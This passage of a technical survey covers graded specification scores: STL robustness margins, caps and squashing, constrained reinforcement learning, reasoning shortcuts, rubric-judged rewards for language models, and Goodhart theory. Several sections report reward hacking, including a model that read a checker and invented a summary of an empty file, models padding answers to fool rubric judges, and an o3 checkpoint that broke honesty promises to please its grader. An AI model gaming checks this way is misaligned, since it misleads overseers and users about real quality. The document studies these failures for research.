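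Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, for some "eventually" specifications, the policy with the highest expected margin also has the highest probability of success. The main condition is that states closer to the goal region, or deeper inside it, tend to have higher margins. However, cases like A and B, where the policy with the higher expected margin succeeds less often, can still occur under this condition. Suppose a robot must eventually enter a zone, and its margin is −1 outside, 0.1 just inside the edge and 2 in the middle. One policy always stops just inside. The other reaches the middle 70% of the time and otherwise never gets in. The second policy has a higher expected margin but a lower probability of success. The proof misses such cases because it varies the probability of success while holding fixed how deep the successful runs go.

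### Looking at the worst runs

Later work uses risk measures from finance to describe the bad runs that an average can hide. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) defines the risk that a random system fails to satisfy a specification robustly, and shows how to use data to estimate a cautious upper bound on the value at risk. With the signs reversed so that higher is better, the value at risk at the 95% level is the margin that at least 95% of runs reach. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) adds estimates of the conditional value at risk, the average margin over the worst 5% of runs, and uses the approach to assess four neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane.

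Both measures rank A above B at the 95% level, with margins of 0.1 and −1. But they can differ when failures are rarer. If a policy has a margin of 0.5 in 96% of runs and −10 in the other 4%, its value at risk is 0.5, while its conditional value at risk is −7.9. Both measures still depend on the units of the margin, and both rise if the policy enlarges the margin in its worst runs, even when that margin was already ample.

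### Rewarding only satisfaction

Maximizing the probability of satisfaction, Pr(ρ ≥ 0), is the most direct way to remove the incentive for excess margin. This objective ranks A above B in any units. Its drawback is the loss of partial credit, which Aksaray and colleagues' second task illustrates. It also gives the same score to a policy that barely passes and one that passes comfortably, if both always pass in training. If the real world is noisier than the simulator, the policy that barely passes may fail much more often.

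A designer can restore some safety margin by raising the threshold. Maximizing Pr(ρ ≥ δ) rewards a margin of δ but nothing beyond it. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to timing by maximizing the probability that a run would still satisfy its specification after any delay of up to δ steps. A delivery robot trained this way would be rewarded for allowing for a two-minute delay, but not for arriving an hour early. The paper's second objective maximizes the expected value of the worst margin over all delays up to δ. This gives more information about near misses, but it again rewards excess distance.

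### Capping and squashing the margin

Capping the margin ρ at c, so that the score is min(ρ, c), keeps the partial credit for failing runs but removes the reward for any margin beyond c. Squashing flattens the score gradually. For example, the hyperbolic tangent tanh(ρ/s) is close to ρ/s when the margin is small relative to s, and it levels off at −1 and 1. With a larger s, it levels off at larger margins.

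The table applies these scores to policies A and B.

| Score to be averaged | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.10 | 1.10 | B |
| Margin capped at 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.23 | A |
| Margin capped at 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| tanh(ρ/s), s = 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | B |
| tanh(ρ/s), s = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.40 | A |
| 1 if satisfied, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | A |

A cap helps here only if it is below about 0.57, and squashing helps only if s is below about 0.24. As s shrinks, tanh(ρ/s) approaches 1 for every pass and −1 for every failure, so maximizing its average becomes the same as maximizing the probability of satisfaction. By choosing s, the designer therefore chooses a point between that objective and maximizing the average margin.

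The function tanh(ρ/s) flattens the score for large misses as well as large margins. Its slope is 42% of its maximum when the margin is s and only 1% when it is 3s. The flattening is intended for large positive margins, but the curve is symmetric, so a run that misses by 3s also gets almost no partial credit for improving. A cap avoids this because it only flattens the score above c. With noise, a capped score still rewards aiming somewhat above c on average, because a run that aims for exactly c will sometimes fall short.

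An upper limit on the margin can still leave an incentive to increase it. *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap, 2022) keeps the margin between a floor that rises over time and a ceiling, ρmax, which is the largest margin the system can reach. The reward is ρ + γ(t) − ρmax, where ρ is the margin and γ(t) shrinks over time, which raises the floor. This reward rises one for one with the margin all the way to the ceiling. In the paper's pendulum task, the specification itself limits the margin to 0.05, because the angle must stay within 0.05 of a target.

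### Video2STL

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses squashing in a system that learns robot tasks from videos. An AI model that processes images and text lists the events in a video of a person or animal and turns them into STL formulas with the numbers left blank, such as "eventually the object is near the goal, and soon afterwards it is at the goal". The system fills in the numbers from the robot's own successful runs, so those runs determine how close counts as "near".

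At each step, the robot receives the average of tanh(ρᵢ/sᵢ) over the formulas that cover a short period. In the object-handling tasks, sᵢ is a typical size of formula i's margin in successful runs. A margin of that size scores 0.76, so enlarging it can add at most 0.24. Dividing by sᵢ also cancels the units, since converting metres to millimetres multiplies both ρᵢ and sᵢ by 1000. A surplus on one formula can still offset a failure on another, but no formula can contribute more than 1 to the sum being averaged.

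The robot gets a separate progress reward for longer sequences of events. If a task has K stages, the robot gets 1/K the first time it completes each one in order. It can't collect more by pushing an object in and out of the goal, because each stage is rewarded only once.

Atasever and colleagues compared this reward with the benchmark's hand-written reward and with Text2Reward, which uses a language model to write the reward as code. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a simulated robot met the benchmark's success condition at least once, then the percentage in which it met the condition at the end of the run.

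| Task | Video2STL | Hand-written | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 98 / 95 | 73 / 52 | 98 / 96 |
| Place a sphere | 91 / 75 | 55 / 55 | failed |
| Stand a peg upright | 59 / 5 | 98 / 47 | 97 / 50 |
| Average of four tasks | 85.8 / 67.0 | 81.5 / 59.5 | 65.0 / 42.3 |

Video2STL did best on average, but the comparison changes the whole reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of squashing. A test with a four-legged robot has the same limitation, because the Video2STL reward also contained a term for matching the target speed. In that test, two versions of Video2STL kept the robot's speed within 15% of the target in every run, at targets from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, while the hand-written reward failed in nearly all runs at 2 m/s and above. At 0.3 m/s, the robot used almost three times as much energy per metre with either version as it did with Text2Reward, which also matched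 the target speed in every run.

In the peg task, the benchmark counts a peg as upright even if the robot is still holding it, but the specification from the video also required the robot to let go. This was harder and arguably closer to what a person would want. The robot often released the peg before it had settled, and the peg fell over. Atasever and colleagues trace this to the tolerance for "upright", which the system had set at 15.9° from successful runs, although the peg topples at 11.8°. A peg leaning at 14° therefore had a positive margin even though it was about to fall.

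Here a larger margin would have been better because the threshold was too lenient. A peg needed a margin of at least 4.1° to stay up. Caps and squashing are suitable only if there is little value in exceeding the threshold. If the designer sets the threshold wrong, they may remove the incentive for a larger margin that would have made up for the mistake. The progress reward doesn't help either, since the robot keeps what it earned for a stage even if the peg falls later.

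### Using the specification as a constraint

Another approach is to maximize something else, such as speed or fuel economy, and require only that the behaviour meet the specification. Excess margin then earns nothing, and the other objective decides between behaviours that pass. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, state the problem as

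maximize J(π) subject to J_STL(π) ≥ l,

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward for performance, J_STL(π) is its expected total reward for meeting the specification, and l is a threshold. To solve this with ordinary reinforcement learning, they combine the two into

J(π) + κ · (J_STL(π) − l).

The weight on the specification, κ, is called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises κ while the policy is below the threshold and lowers it while the policy is above, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance.

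If J_STL were the expected margin and l were zero, policy B would pass with 1.1. Ikemoto and Ushio avoid this by ignoring the size of the margin. In their first task, a wheeled robot must visit two regions at least once in every 100 steps, while using little energy and staying inside its working area. It receives about 0 at each step where its recent movements meet this requirement and −1 where they don't.

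Because this reward gives no partial credit, the robot spent the first half of its 600,000 training steps learning only to satisfy the specification. It then reached the threshold fairly quickly and improved its performance without falling far below the threshold. Without this first stage, it rarely satisfied the specification, so κ kept growing until the learner effectively ignored energy use. In a second task, where the robot had to reach either region and stay there, the learner that skipped the first stage kept its performance reward high but remained far below the threshold.

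With preparation, both policies ended up near the threshold. A constraint encourages this whenever the two goals conflict. A delivery robot that minimizes travel time subject to a clearance of at least 1 m will pass people at almost exactly 1 m, so a small sensor error will make it violate the requirement. The designer can require 1.3 m instead, which adds a fixed amount of protection without rewarding the robot for staying 10 m away. But the optimization that used to inflate the margin now goes into reducing travel time, which is also a proxy.

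A threshold on total reward is also looser than the specification. In the first task, Ikemoto and Ushio set the threshold l to −40 and multiplied each step's reward by 0.99 for every earlier step. The threshold had to allow some failures because the robot starts outside both regions and can't avoid early penalties. With these numbers, it can fail for the first 50 steps and still pass. But late failures are discounted so heavily that a robot that stopped visiting the regions and failed at every step from 400 to 1000 would lose less than 2 points. It could therefore meet the constraint while clearly violating the specification.

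The algorithm also has to estimate J_STL, and when it overestimates, κ falls too early and the learner gives up real compliance for better performance. When Ikemoto and Ushio removed a technique that counteracts overoptimistic estimates, the policy met the threshold during preparation but got worse at satisfying the specification once it began optimizing performance. A simpler learning algorithm that also lacked the technique stayed far below the threshold.

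## What if the measurement behind the score can be fooled?

Aggregators, caps and constraints all use predicate values, which may come from a sensor, a simulator, a neural network that classifies pictures, or a language model that judges text. A clearance margin of 0.2 m means that the delivery robot kept 1.2 m away from people only if its distance measurements were right.

### Why logic can't correct a bad measurement

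A degree of satisfaction depends only on the measured values. If two runs produce the same measurements, they get the same score, even if the robot hit somebody in one of them. A different t-norm or aggregator would change both scores equally. Soundness also covers only the recorded signal.

The structure of a formula can still make random errors more or less harmful. Suppose one reading in a thousand is wrong in the robot's favour, independently of the others. A robot that comes too close at ten moments passes "always stay more than 1 m from people" only if all ten readings are wrong. A robot that never reaches the goal passes "eventually reach the goal" if even one reading is wrong, and the chance of that over 1000 moments is about 63%.

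Optimization makes measurement errors much more harmful because an optimizer doesn't pick behaviours at random. Suppose the robot's person detector works on 999 of every 1000 candidate routes and fails only on those through a dim corridor, which is also the shortest way to the goal. A planner that favours short routes will choose the corridor every time. Every reading there is wrong in the same direction, so the "always" rule gives no protection. A second sensor that works in the dark might, but adding one would change the measurement rather than the formula.

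Language models can find such gaps by reading the check. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models tasks and told them that a program would check only whether each answer existed and had the right format. One task was to summarize an article whose file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary. Across eight settings of this kind, models exploited the check 32% to 170% more often after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks than before it. A graded score built on the same format check would have the same gap, although the checks in these tasks were not graded specifications.

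### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network to recognize concepts in a picture and fixed logical rules to derive an answer from them. Training usually checks only the final answer, so the network can learn a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines this as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

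*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network calls every red light a pedestrian and every pedestrian a red light. The car still stops in exactly the right cases:

| What is there | What the network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | go |
| red light | pedestrian | stop |
| pedestrian | red light | stop |
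| both | both | stop |

Fuzzy truth values don't reveal that the network has swapped the two concepts. The order of the inputs makes no difference to any version of fuzzy "or", so the truth value stays the same. The mistake matters when somebody reuses the network. An ambulance that may pass red lights but must stop for people would drive at people, because the network would identify them as red lights.

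*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such mistakes and vacuous satisfaction as separate kinds of shortcut. The car's rule is not vacuous, because it determines the action in every case and the action is always right.

According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts occur whenever the rules allow a system to derive the right answer from wrong concepts. The paper adds that softening the logic, as fuzzy systems do, usually preserves them, because an assignment that is optimal under the strict rules normally stays optimal under the softened ones.

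### How many wrong readings fit the rule?

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes an experiment in which a network had to read three bits, each 0 or 1. The training answer was their XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The network learned to produce the right XOR while misreading the bits. When the researchers also required it to reconstruct the input from the bits it had read, it succeeded but still misread them.

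Counting the possibilities shows why. There are eight patterns of three bits, four with an odd number of ones and four with an even number. The table gives the number of ways to assign bits that get every answer right. In each row, only one of these assignments is correct.

| How the network reads the bits | Assignments that fit every answer |
|---|---|
| All three at once | 4⁸ = 65,536 |
| All three at once, and no two patterns get the same bits | 4! · 4! = 576 |
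| Each bit separately, with its own detector | 4 |
| Each bit separately, with one shared detector | 1 |

In the first row, the network can assign any of four patterns to each input. Reconstruction requires it to keep the eight inputs distinct, which removes most of the wrong assignments but leaves 575. With separate detectors, any two can swap 0 and 1 and the answer will still be right, because the two mistakes cancel out. A shared detector that swapped them would make three mistakes and turn odd into even, so the training answers rule it out. With only two bits, it would make two mistakes and get every answer right. Whether a shortcut exists therefore depends on both the rule and the design of the network.

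*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* concludes that, in general, training answers alone cannot identify the correct concepts. Adding labels for the concepts themselves can resolve the ambiguity. With separate detectors, labelling the first bit of one picture rules out two of the three wrong assignments, and labelling a second bit rules out the third. A network that reads all the bits at once can treat each pattern as a special case, so it would need labels for all eight patterns.

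Another remedy is to add rules that use the same concepts differently. If the car must also sound its horn for pedestrians but not for red lights, swapping the two concepts produces wrong answers. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) turn this into an algorithm that adds constraints until only one assignment fits. The algorithm needs at most k rounds if it starts with k wrong assignments. They tested it in eight benchmark domains.

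Takemura and colleagues also study when shortcuts are absent, assuming that the network gives a different name to each true concept value. One necessary condition is that swapping two values never produces another assignment that fits. This is not sufficient, because rearranging three or more values might produce one even when no single swap does. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

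Stronger optimization neither causes nor removes these shortcuts, because the correct assignment and the wrong one get the same perfect score. The danger is greater when a measurement error lets wrong behaviour score higher than correct behaviour.

### Scoring text with a checklist

Many tasks for language models, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. Researchers often use a rubric instead, which is a checklist of weighted criteria for a particular question. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward is

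r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted soft-constraint total divided by its largest possible value. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. A response that meets one essential and two optional criteria but misses an important one scores 1.6/2.3, or about 0.70.

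Because each cⱼ is 0 or 1, a model can't inflate the margin on a single criterion. It can still raise its score by meeting more criteria, and because the score is a sum, easy criteria can offset a hard one. The model can also get the judge to count a criterion as met when it isn't.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and used the rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one comparison, they tested models on 1000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Training with the rubrics gave a score of 35.9%. Training on a judge's rating from 1 to 10 gave 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%. Using one generic checklist for every question also did worse than using rubrics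 specific to each question.

The best version showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for one overall rating instead of using the formula. The HealthBench results also have a weakness, because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Any of its mistakes that the trained model had learned to exploit would also have raised the model's test score. This objection applies less to multiple-choice science questions, where rubrics beat the simple rating by up to 7% in relative terms.

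Gains on one kind of task can also come with losses on another. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes an independent test of Rubicon-Preview, an openly available model trained with rubrics. The model did better than its base model on several open-ended writing benchmarks but worse on two instruction-following benchmarks.

### Credit that other judges reject

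*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

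At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to count as met in the previous 25 steps. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference judges before training: medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with reference judges before training: science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
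| Exploitation rate: medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Exploitation rate: science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

Before training, only about 10% of the weak judge's decisions in medicine gave wrong credit. During training, wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% of what the model was newly earning. These shares have a different denominator from the 10% figure, but the judge and the questions stayed the same during the rise, so the model must have moved towards responses that this judge gets wrong. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

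Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrong credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

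*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o mini again supplied the reward, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, graded test answers every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

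A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors could change as the responses change. But the responses suggest exploitation. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the length limit.

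### Which mistakes does a model find first?

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and recorded the original score separately.

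In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus. In the other two it never did, probably because the feature was rare in that kind of text. The next table covers the three of those six settings that used an instruction-following task. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. The last column gives the trained model's score on a separate instruction-following test.

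| Feature earning the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus, so all three bonuses left it worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good responses also reinforces whatever features they contain, so a model finds a bias sooner if good responses already tend to trigger it. Six cases are too few to establish this firmly, but if it is right, the biases that look most harmless at the start cause trouble first.

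### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge doesn't help with requirements that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

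The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that require a response to contain something, and only about 9% was on being correct or leaving things out. Such an imbalance arises easily because facts to include are simple to list, while nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and made more false claims.

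*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses a criterion from these rubrics that is met when the response recommends seeing a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, without considering whether the patient is in danger.

The strong judge still reduced the damage. In judgements made without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each setting had only one training run, and the reference judges are language models that may miss the same flaws as the training judge.

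That last problem can be serious. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which two judges saw pairs of answers without a rubric. In medicine, the judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so at least one was a poor guide to quality. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, and the evidence of harm is strongest in medicine.

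### Vetoes and groups of criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the damage to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

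| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a question about a baby with a fever. It failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. The response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels that credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

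Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model independently meets two easy ones with probability 0.9 each and a hard one with probability 0.1. The chance of meeting all three and earning the group's credit is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081. Raising the hard criterion's probability by 0.1 adds 0.081 to this chance, while doing the same for an easy one adds only 0.009. Under a sum with equal weights, both improvements would be worth the same. But masking occurs again if the model never meets the hard criterion, because improving the easy ones then earns nothing.

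The researchers tested the incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, a rough measure of the noise.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

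Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain one relevant term and end up with a higher score. The veto has the clearest effect. It makes a needless test, which previously carried no penalty, the most heavily penalized of the three edits.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, or about 38%. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third. Asking the judge for one overall rating based on the original list recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating works better than the sum. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so their length was more a symptom of the problem than a cause.

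Grouping also makes the judge's job harder. With ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict on a whole group, and the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was giving credit for meeting only part of a criterion. A weak judge might therefore credit incomplete groups. The improvement also appears with a different judge and with criteria kept out of training, so the training judge's leniency doesn't fully explain it. But even with ProRubric, the model's appropriateness was well below its level before training.

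### Adding, rewriting and dropping criteria

A rubric can fail because a criterion has a loophole or because the rubric doesn't cover a new kind of exploitation. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating rubrics during training, by rewriting the criterion in the first case and adding one in the second.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to focus on distinguishing between the best responses. Suppose a score ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half. The response with the highest score is only average, so strong optimization gains nothing over picking at random. If the score instead reverses the worse half and ranks the better half correctly, the response with the highest score is the best.

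They therefore gave a language model two of the best available responses to a question and asked it to add or refine criteria that would tell them apart. In one medical example, the new criterion required the response to recommend urgent imaging. After several rounds with varied responses, the rubrics gave the better of two strong responses the higher score 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can't be fairly compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For weaker responses, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

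After training with the refined rubrics, the model's answers to medical questions beat those of a reference model 34.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after training with the original rubrics. In finance, the figures were 49.6% and 37.2%. During longer training, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline without preventing it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so flaws in its judgment wouldn't show up in the win rates. Scores on HealthBench and a professional finance benchmark also improved, which makes this less of a concern.

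Yang and colleagues keep the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each training step. All responses to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A template that satisfies "well organized" then gets credit only on some steps, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

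Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time, and this version did better in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than no intervention, possibly because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

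Another option is to stop training before the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no extra judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

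### Models that aim at the grader

A model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and gave copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

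This suggests that fixing a loophole in a rubric may change what a model predicts the judge will reward without changing its tendency to seek the judge's approval. Højmark and colleagues did not compare graded scores with pass-or-fail rewards, so their results do not show that graded scores are especially likely to create that tendency.

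## What does theory predict as optimization gets stronger?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the training judge's score kept rising while the stronger judge's score peaked and fell. Several theories predict when a proxy and a goal will diverge like this. They are about rewards in general, not STL margins or fuzzy truth values specifically, so the applications to the delivery robot below are inferences rather than published results.

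### Selecting the highest score

The simplest model is regressional Goodhart, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0, the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance s². A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) implies that a candidate with score m has an expected true value of m/(1 + s²). This is 80% of the score if s is 0.5 and 20% if s is 2.

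More search still helps in this model, because the true value of the chosen route keeps rising on average, even though the gap between its score and its true value grows. With s = 1, the best-scoring of 100 routes has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. These averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7 for the best of 10,000 routes, and to 6.9 and 3.4 for the best of a million.

This can change if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such an error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then selecting ever higher scores brings the expected true value back toward its overall average, which is what picking at random would give.

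For example, suppose the true values of routes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot's person detector is exact on 99.9% of routes. On the rest, it adds an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The planner picks at random from the routes that score above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Share of routes above it | Average true value | Average if the detector never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
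| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 660 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,900 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 97,000 | 0.2 | 10.1 |

With a cutoff of 3, most high scorers are good routes. As the cutoff rises, very good routes become rare much faster than very large errors, so at a cutoff of 5 nearly all the high scorers are detector failures. A tester who checked only moderately high scores would conclude that the score was reliable.

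### When does the goal get worse?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which excessive optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes as the cutoff rises:

- no Goodhart effect: the score remains correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum;
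- benign: the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum;
- weak: the goal's expected value stays below some level short of its maximum;
- strong: the goal approaches its minimum.

The model with independent normal errors is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend it to errors that depend on the true value. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average true value above a high cutoff m is about

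(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is greater than b, which makes this fraction positive. If the errors vary more than the true values, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so choosing a route with a higher score means choosing a worse route, even without heavy tails. This could happen to the robot if routes that pass close to people in the dark were both the most dangerous and the most overrated.

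Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example of the strong effect. The true value is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where it is smallest. At one setting of their parameters, a cutoff of 20 reduces the average true value to about 0.0025. A somewhat lighter tail makes the average fall faster in this example, because an error of a given size then implies an even lower true value. The storeroom robot is similar in that the distance that raises its score also keeps it from delivering anything.

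An error can average zero at every true value and still undermine selection. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for exceptional runs but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary runs, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The highest scorers are then nearly all ordinary runs with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, their average true value should approach 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because runs at the top of the ordinary range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, further selection eventually stops helping.

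### What does a ceiling change?

A fuzzy truth value can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome they describe, in which the reward grows without limit while the true value doesn't improve.

For STL margins, the effect of a heavy-tailed error depends on whether the score is their minimum or their mean. The upper tail of a minimum is no heavier than that of any single margin, but one heavy-tailed margin can dominate a mean. For example, the delivery robot's goal margin is at most 0.5 because distance can't be negative, so the minimum of its three margins can't exceed 0.5, however badly the clearance sensor fails. If the score is the mean, a clearance error of 300 m adds 100 to it.

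A ceiling also creates ties. Suppose one route in 1000 should have a truth value of 1, and another one in 100 gets it because the detector fails. Ten out of every eleven perfect scores are then false, and searching a million more routes doesn't change that proportion. This is a weak Goodhart effect, since the true value levels off below its maximum. It can become worse if the planner breaks ties by route length and the detector fails on the shortest routes.

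Some differences in score above a ceiling may also reflect real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, for which rare, very large gains and losses matter. If the designer clips its reward, the agent has no reason to account for their full size.

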